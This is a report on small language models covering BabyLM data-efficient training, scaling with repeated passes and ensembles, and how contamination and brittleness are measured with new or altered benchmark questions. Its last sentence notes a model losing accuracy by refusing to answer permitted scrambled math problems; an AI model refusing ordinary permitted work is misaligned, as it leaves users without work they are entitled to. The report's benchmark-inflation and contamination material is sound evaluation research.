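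Training the larger GPT-BERT takes about 6 × 120 million × 1.6 billion, or 1.2 × 10^18, operations, about 270,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Yet some 2025 entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first round's winners had already beaten Llama 2 on the contest's tests. Judging grammar evidently needs little scale of any kind. Entries that used no other model also needed little total development compute, so they are clearer counterexamples to the need for scale than any distilled model, though only for a modest ability.

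World knowledge has improved much less. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a best EWoK score of 58.4%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists 59.5% as the highest in the 2026 Strict track.

The 2026 Strict-Small leaderboard shows a similar pattern. In early September, the top model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 37.38 for the GPT-2 baseline. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe how an AI research system designed and trained this model. The system paired passages with short restatements of the same content and used the words this saved to add 20% more pairs. But the leading models they compare scored only 17% to 29% on Entity Tracking (chance is 20%) and 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge (chance is 37.5%).

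### Teachers inside and outside the word limit

BabyLlama, from the first round, has 58 million parameters and learns from the probabilities predicted by two teacher models with 360 million and 705 million parameters. The teachers train on the same small collection as the student, so they add compute but no outside text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) used this method with 10 million words. Training the teachers and the student took 8 to 12.5 GPU hours in total, compared with less than one hour for the same student without teachers.

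The choice of text also affected which skills the models learned. Distilled students trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* scored about 8 points lower on BLiMP than students trained on the BabyLM collection, but about 20 points higher on Entity Tracking.

Other entrants used teacher models trained on far more than 100 million words. In 2024, some entrants trained their models on text from GPT-4. In 2025, a separate track allowed Llama teachers with up to 8 billion parameters. The winner of that track used a Llama model to rate the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and used the ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student scored 54.4 on the language tests, well below GPT-BERT. The organizers also trained a student with GPT-2's design, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher to correct its writing. That student scored 54.1, slightly lower than the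 same design without a teacher.

The rules are probably why these teachers helped so much less than DeepSeek-R1 did. Text generated by the teacher counts toward the word limit, so it displaces other training text. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities only if the teacher's own training text also fits within the limit.

### Higher scores from more compute

In 2024, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, even though all had the same limit on training words. The organizers found that this relationship was statistically significant and that more passes over the text improved results. This gave teams with more hardware an advantage, which was one reason the organizers limited the number of passes the following year.

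After that change, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in either the Strict or Strict-Small track. This suggests that repeated passes accounted for much of the earlier advantage. But the tracks had only 7 and 15 models, which differed in many ways besides compute, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

Compute can partly substitute for text because each pass over a sentence changes a model's parameters only slightly, leaving more to learn from later passes. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier researchers found that repeating text for up to four passes was almost as useful as training on the same amount of new text, but the gains shrank rapidly after that.

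Eventually the model overfits. It learns the exact wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, discuss a scaling law by Lovelace and colleagues that includes this effect:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes, and P, γ, δ and κ are further fitted constants. With one pass, the last term, a penalty for overfitting, is zero, and the formula is the same as Hoffmann and colleagues'. With more passes, the third term shrinks but the penalty grows. The penalty is also larger for bigger models and smaller when there is more text. Under this formula, adding parameters or passes eventually makes the model worse.

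### Getting more from 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text to find out how much unlimited compute could help when text is limited. With ordinary settings, too many passes over this text raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

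They first increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing their parameters back up, while the quirks of individual sentences tend to fade. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

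with N in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43.

Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions worked better still. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so some of their errors cancel out. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

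| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one 300-million-parameter model | 3.57 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| One 300-million-parameter student of those eight | 3.36 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

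With ordinary settings, reaching the last figure would take 5.17 times as much text. That number depends on a series of extrapolations, but the team also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which gave a gain equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

The team had the eight-model ensemble, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, generate new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. This student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single model. Another student, with just one teacher of its own size, also improved, to about 3.43. Neither student needed to learn from a larger network, which supports Lu and Liu's finding that a student can learn from a teacher no stronger than itself.

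The eight-model ensemble needed more compute than a single model. Training one 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes over 200 million tokens takes 6 × 300 million × 3.2 billion, or 5.8 × 10^18, operations. If each member of the ensemble made twice as many passes, as the team's rule for ensembles recommends, training all eight took 9.2 × 10^19 operations, or 16 times as many. The finished student is small and uses text efficiently, but developing it took many times the compute of an ordinary model of its size.

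### Hundreds of passes

In 2026, Baron and colleagues extended these methods by training on 100 million tokens and working out how to divide compute among model size, passes over the data and ensemble members. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations, and according to the fitted law, more compute would raise the loss. Their own recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Weight decay has to rise with both model size and the number of passes. By their formula, doubling the passes requires about 58% more weight decay.

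In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1.8 billion parameters for up to 960 total passes over 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, and saved a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy also learned from the previous one's probabilities. The final predictions were a weighted average of many copies' predictions. The team estimates that this method does as well as a standard one trained on 12.9 times as much text.

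The 960 training passes took about 1.0 × 10^21 operations (6 × 1.8 billion parameters × 96 billion tokens), more than twice as many as training phi-1. The method can also take a lot of compute to run after training. In the 256-pass version, the best result came from averaging 128 copies, which together have 230 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. Averaging eight copies kept most of the benefit, but they still have 14.4 billion parameters in total.

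A model can also use more compute to compensate for having fewer parameters. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a BabyLM model with 12 million parameters that runs the same layers repeatedly. It scored 71.2% on BLiMP, 6 points higher than a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size, but its overall score was 2 points lower.

### How these models compare with ordinary small models

Even with a 12.9-fold gain in efficiency, training on 100 million tokens is equivalent to training on only about 1.3 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times that amount. That model solves over 40% of the math problems in GSM8K, and BabyLM's tests include nothing comparable.

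The BabyLM organizers considered replacing their fine-tuning tests with prompts, but found that the models had been trained on too little text to learn new tasks reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite research in which the internal mechanisms for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model in the Strict track sees only about 1.6 billion tokens, even with ten passes over its training text.

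Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble also has modest abilities. It scores 49.5% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, and 67.7% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%. phi-1.5 used only slightly more training compute and matched a 7-billion-parameter model on most common-sense tests, but it learned from far more text. Using more compute to repeat a small collection of text doesn't seem to make up for the facts and problems missing from it.

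These methods may be more useful for teaching a specialty to a model already trained on a broad range of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the settings from earlier work, its average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised this to 35.8%, and averaging eight such models raised it to 40.6%. Training one model on the full 73 billion tokens with the earlier settings gave 39.2%.

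The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble. Smaller batches alone had added almost 4 points in the 4-billion-token runs, and the 73-billion-token run did not use them. The ensemble also has eight times as many parameters and needs eight times as much compute per token when answering.

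## Tests for contamination with newly written questions

Anyone who doubts a BabyLM score can search the organizers' small training collection for the test questions. Most other small models train on trillions of tokens that their developers have not released, and even the developers can miss test questions in that much text. Researchers have therefore started comparing a model's score on an old benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much better on the old benchmark, something other than ability is probably raising its score.

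### How test material reaches training data

The simplest form of contamination is training on copies of the test questions. Benchmarks are public, and people post the questions online, often with solutions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can still point a model toward the right answer after the copies are deleted, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, distilled samples and synthetic data. The last two are a particular concern for small models, because many are trained on a larger model's output. If the larger model has memorized a test question, that output can include the solution.

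Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training it on any test material. If they try many data mixtures, or save many copies of a model during training, and keep the model that scores best, its score may be partly due to luck on those questions.

Most developers, including DeepSeek and Weibo, rely on searches for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a new family of open models, acknowledges that its search for runs of eight tokens cannot find a question that has been paraphrased or translated.

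Slight rewording is enough to hide a test question from such a search. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword test questions. In one GSM8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", with the problem's numbers and answer unchanged. In three MMLU subjects, a search for ten-word matches found none of the reworded questions. A slower method found nearly all of them. It picks out the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then has GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same question.

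With this method, the team found versions of 26 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a sample of StarCoder's training data, and versions of 21 in CodeAlpaca. MathInstruct, a training set for mathematics, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 questions in the MATH test. Some of these matches are almost unavoidable, such as a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which is a standard exercise for beginners. But StarCoder was the larger model that phi-1 beat on HumanEval, so contamination may have raised both models' scores in that comparison.

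*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that standard searches still miss most of the reworded duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo, a family of open models. Every Olmo training set contained duplicates of problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

### A 13-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's scores

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on reworded test questions, then gave the models the original tests to find out how much this training could raise their scores.

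| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

The 13-billion-parameter models reached about GPT-4's level on all three benchmarks and beat its score of 67.0% on HumanEval. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on MMLU even when the questions it had trained on were Chinese translations.

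The models went through the MMLU questions 16 times, which is extreme exposure. In an ordinary pre-training collection, a reworded question is one document among many millions, and a model may not learn much from it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites research in which the effect of contaminated data depended on the model's size, its learning rate and when in training the data appeared. The experiment shows that a small model can match a large one's score by training on reworded test questions, and that the usual search would not detect it, but it doesn't show that any released model did this.

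### GSM1k: 1,205 new arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested released models on new questions. A team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, paid people to write problems like those in GSM8K without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K examples and had to match the number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers. The team called the test GSM1k and kept it private.

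A lower score on the new test suggests contamination only if the two tests are equally hard. When the team hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. The table shows how far scores fell from GSM8K to GSM1k, with averages calculated from the published results. A negative number means a higher score on the new test.

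| Family | Models tested | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| CodeLlama | 11 | −0.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
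| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

All six Phi models did worse on the new questions, as did nine of the ten Mistral models. phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, and Mistral 7B fell from 39.1% to 36.4%. A drop as small as Mistral 7B's could easily be chance in a single model, but drops in nine models from the same family are less likely to be.

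The results also bear on the dispute over phi-1.5, whose score fell from 32.4% on the benchmark to 27.4% on the new questions, a drop of about a sixth. Its critics were right that the benchmark overstated its ability, but most of its score reflected real ability. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about overfitted models in general. phi-2 solved half of the new problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

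The largest models' scores fell the least on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have also seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

Large models' scores drop less than small models' on new questions partly because strong models have less room to improve. Memorizing a question raises a score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct got 31.0% of the new questions wrong, and its score dropped by 6.2 points, a fifth of its error rate. The 70-billion-parameter version got 10.0% wrong and dropped by 1.4 points, about a seventh of its error rate. The small model's drop is over four times as large in points, but only about 1.4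 times as large as a share of its errors.

Memorization doesn't fully explain the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops, 7.2 points, came from a mathematics model that assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions leaked through a second model that graded the first model's reasoning during training. They also suggest that some developers chose their training data or their final model with the benchmark in mind.

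### How much of the small models' lead survives

Most small models kept over 80% of their GSM8K score on the new questions. But the case against scale usually relies on small models outscoring larger ones, and a modest drop can erase a narrow lead. The table compares pairs of models from Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Small model | Larger model | Lead on GSM8K | Lead on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
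| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 2 70B | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | Llama 2 7B | 18.3 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | Llama 2 13B | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| phi-2 (2.7 billion) | Llama 2 70B | 1.4 | −4.0 |

On the newly written questions, the small models kept roughly three-quarters or more of each of their three largest leads. Phi-1.5's lead over Llama 2 13B shrank by two-thirds, and the two narrowest leads vanished or reversed. Each lead is uncertain by a few points. Small models had therefore really overtaken some larger, older ones in grade-school arithmetic, but a claim that one of them has only just caught up with a particular large model needs a new test.

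GSM1k cannot detect every kind of test preparation. Its problems closely resemble GSM8K's, so a model trained on thousands of synthetic look-alikes will do well on both.

### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, point out that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k might explain some of the drops. Their method corrects for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with others. They run about 20 well-known models on an original benchmark and on a reference version, then fit a curve, H, that converts a score on the reference version into the expected score on the original. If a model scores R on the reference version and S on the original, the estimated inflation is

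δ = S − H(R).

In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference version. Other models with that score typically get 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so its score is inflated by 35 points. The team then repeatedly redraws the questions and comparison models at random to check whether chance could explain the gap.

The method uses three kinds of reference test: the original questions reworded by GPT-4 Turbo, new questions that GPT-4 Turbo writes in the same style, and a different benchmark of the same skill. When the team deliberately contaminated 61 models, the method detected 98% of them using the new questions. The table shows some of the released models that it flagged.

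| Model | Inflated benchmark | Compared with | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | new questions | 8.3 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | GSM8K | new questions | 5.4 |
| The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard | GSM8K | new questions | about 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC (school science) | new questions | 6.6 |
| Yi 34B | ARC | new questions | about 6 |
| phi-2 | GSM8K | MathQA | 36.4 |
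| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | MathQA | 16.3 |

When Dekoninck and colleagues only reworded the questions, no well-known model's score fell significantly. Some larger models also had inflated scores. The three leaderboard models had outscored thousands of others, so selection by score may explain their results.

The Phi models' very large figures are probably misleading. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA is multiple-choice and requires an immediate answer. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the immediate-answer format puts small models trained for reasoning at a disadvantage. When they used new questions in GSM8K's style, they did not flag either Phi model, which seems to conflict with the GSM1k results. This is possibly because a GPT model wrote the new questions. The Phi models had trained on a great deal of GPT-written text, so the questions may have suited them unusually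 well. Humans wrote GSM1k, which makes it the better test for these models.

To test academic knowledge, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice questions from over a thousand websites for *MMLU-CF*, reworded them, shuffled the options and kept 10,000 of the questions private. Models typically scored 11 to 19 points lower than on MMLU, at least partly because the team chose harder questions. phi-4's score fell from 84.8% to 67.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 86.3% to 68.8%, so phi-4 remained within about a point of a model five times its size. Its gap with GPT-4o widened from 3 points to nearly 6. Microsoft created both phi-4 and this benchmark, so the comparison is not independent.

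### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

A simpler test is to show a model part of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on which DeepSeek and Weibo built many of their small reasoning models. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed a MATH-500 question about whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

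The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On incomplete questions from LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, it scored only 2.0%. Its training data evidently included many of the older questions, though these results don't show how many it could have solved anyway. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model is strong in mathematics and does well on newer tests too.

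The finding helps explain why several teams saw Qwen2.5 models improve on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or favored wrong answers. Llama models did not improve with such rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that this training leads Qwen to retrieve memorized answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

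Shao and colleagues had suggested instead that the training brings out useful habits Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code. The arithmetic experiment doesn't fully rule this out, because such habits may be less useful for long calculations with decimals. But later evidence favors memorization. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama and Olmo models do not, and misleading rewards hardly helped on LiveMathBench.

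For models built on Qwen2.5, then, scores on MATH-500 are unreliable, and scores on AIME 2024 are somewhat doubtful. DeepSeek's results suggest that memorization had only a small effect on its students' scores. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored less than 4 points higher on MATH-500 than its 8-billion-parameter Llama student, whose base model had memorized few of the questions. The Qwen model had also had far more training in mathematics, which could account for some of that gap, so memorization probably added a few points at most.

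### Luck on a 30-question contest

Small reasoning models' headline scores often come from AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models repeatedly to measure how much their scores vary by chance. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Two runs of this model could easily differ by 7 points.

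Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points. It doesn't remove the luck in which 30 problems the contest happened to include. If a model solves a share p of all problems of this kind, a single run on n randomly chosen problems has a standard deviation of

√(p × (1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.287 and n = 30, the standard error is 8.3 points. Variation between runs contributes 4.8 points. Variances add, so the choice of problems contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.8 points. Running a model 64 times, as DeepSeek and Weibo did, doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems. Comparing two models on the same contest cancels only some of it, because the problems may suit one model better.

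Scores also vary with the testing setup. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and adjusting how randomly it picks tokens changed scores by up to 15. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training of DeepSeek's smallest student, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain under standard conditions.

They also compared AIME 2024 with the newer AIME 2025. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the starting model's average on the two contests.

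| Trained model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student, 1.5 billion | distillation | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek's student, 7 billion | distillation | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion | distillation | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2, 7 billion | distillation | 40.7 | 33.7 |
| LIMR, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
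| Open Reasoner Zero, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |

Between 83% and all of the gain from distillation carried over to the newer contest. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR kept nearly all of their gains, but LIMR and Oat-Zero lost theirs. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions from memory but none of the AIME 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. The newer contest may also have been too hard for these models to show much improvement, since their starting model solved only 8.7% of it.

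### Small and large models on later contests

If contamination were the main reason small models do well, their scores should fall further than large models' scores on problems published after both were released. DeepSeek released R1 and its students in January 2025, a month before AIME 2025. The table uses Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores for the students and the published scores for R1. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer on AIME 2025 divided by the odds on AIME 2024.

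| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.7 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| R1's 7-billion-parameter student | 7 billion | 52.3 | 39.0 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.0 | 0.59 |

The odds fell by about 40% for both R1 and the 7-billion-parameter student, and by less for the smallest student. Each contest had only 30 problems, so the differences between models mean little, but the students showed no sign of relying more on memorized problems than R1 did.

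OpenAI's two open models allow a similar check because they came out between the February and November 2025 rounds of the HMMT contest. From the first round to the second, gpt-oss-20b's score rose by 5 points while gpt-oss-120b's stayed the same, so the smaller model's deficit shrank on the newer problems. phi-4 also did well on the November 2024 AMC tests, which it had not been trained on.

These tests work only if the questions appeared after the model's training data was collected. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models in mathematics, whose tests include AIME 2026 and the February 2026 round of HMMT. Those problems could not have been in the training data of models released in 2025, but they may have been in VibeThinker-3B's. Its results on later LeetCode contests are better evidence that it can solve new problems.

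## Tests with altered questions and longer tasks

New questions of a familiar kind can expose contamination, but even an uncontaminated model can be brittle, solving problems in the form it practiced and failing when the form changes. For example, phi-1 could write a neural network with three layers but not one with four. Most people don't phrase their problems like contest questions, and much of their work takes many steps. If small models are more brittle than large ones, equal benchmark scores overstate how far small models have caught up.

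Researchers test for brittleness by altering a question and comparing scores before and after. The comparison is fair only if the altered question is as clear and easy as the original, which can be difficult to achieve.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also includes longer versions with extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one question of the last kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

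| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.0 | 40.1 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 89.0 | 82.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

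The Gemma and Phi models scored 4 to 8 points lower when the questions had new names and numbers, and the drop had no clear relation to model size. Model size mattered much more when the questions were longer. Phi-3-mini was 4 points behind Phi-3-medium on the original questions and almost 16 behind when the questions had two more clauses.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Critics soon objected to the statistics, including in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. A score of 87% on 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a fall of a few points may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their significance test but accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

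Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. All eight have about 9 billion parameters or fewer, but so do 18 of the 20, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that it had understood the altered questions but got the arithmetic wrong.

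The supposedly irrelevant clauses could also be ambiguous, since someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may want them left out of the count. For *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new questions with distracting clauses, and GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. On the full set, GPT-4o's score fell about as far as it had in the original 2024 experiment. On the 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points. Much of GPT-4o's apparent failure in the original experiment therefore seems to have come from ambiguous questions. But the filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, and the rerun included no small open models.

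Newer training seems to have made models less sensitive to changed numbers. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic's altered questions, and having it run code did not make it less sensitive to the changes.

Researchers in 2024 also joined pairs of grade-school questions so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model that solves 80% of single questions should solve about 64% of such pairs if its results on the two questions are independent. Most models solved fewer pairs than their single-question scores implied, and the gap, which leaked test questions did not explain, was larger for smaller, cheaper and mathematics-specialized models.

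### Altered competition problems

Since 2025, researchers have similarly altered the contest problems on which small reasoning models do best. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the numbers in AMC and AIME problems to make several versions of each. Its strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every version, while its loose score gives credit for each version solved.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete over half of the MATH-500 questions from memory, scored 36.9% on the original AMC problems, 22.7% on the loose measure and 2.0% on the strict one. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a newer reasoning model of the same size, scored 73.9%, 72.0% and 57.0% respectively. The strict score would fall even without any memorization, because a model that solves each version 90% of the time solves five in a row only 59% of the time. The loose score is therefore the better guide to brittleness, and by that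 measure better training had nearly removed it at 7 billion parameters. Even the strongest models lost up to 28.1% of their scores on the AIME versions.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite contest problems so that they are harder for other models. The table shows how many of 40 AMC problems each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

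| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 29 | 3 |

The smaller model in every pair lost more problems, though often only one or two more. But on AIME 2024, where the Qwen3 models wrote reasoning traces, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, fell only from 25 correct answers to 24. The dense Llama 3.1 405B fell from 7 to 2, which suggests that training mattered more than size.

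With so few problems, these results are rough. The rewriting also made some problems harder by adding steps or constraints, but Li and colleagues found a significant drop even when only the wording, numbers or irrelevant details had changed, so extra difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambling the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. They used 13 alterations, such as spelling each word backward, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid or mixing its words with those of another problem. In nearly every case they told the model exactly how to undo the change. On average across the 13 alterations, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53% of its accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 47%, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% and GPT-5.4 lost 3%.

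Much of this gap comes from differences in skill at unscrambling text, which is hard for models because they process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student also scored zero on some of the letter-level changes, so a moderate increase in size doesn't solve the problem. The models handled renamed terms fairly well. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 on a task where it scored zero, so many of its attempts probably reached that limit. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly by refusing to answer, which is unrelated to brittle reasoning.

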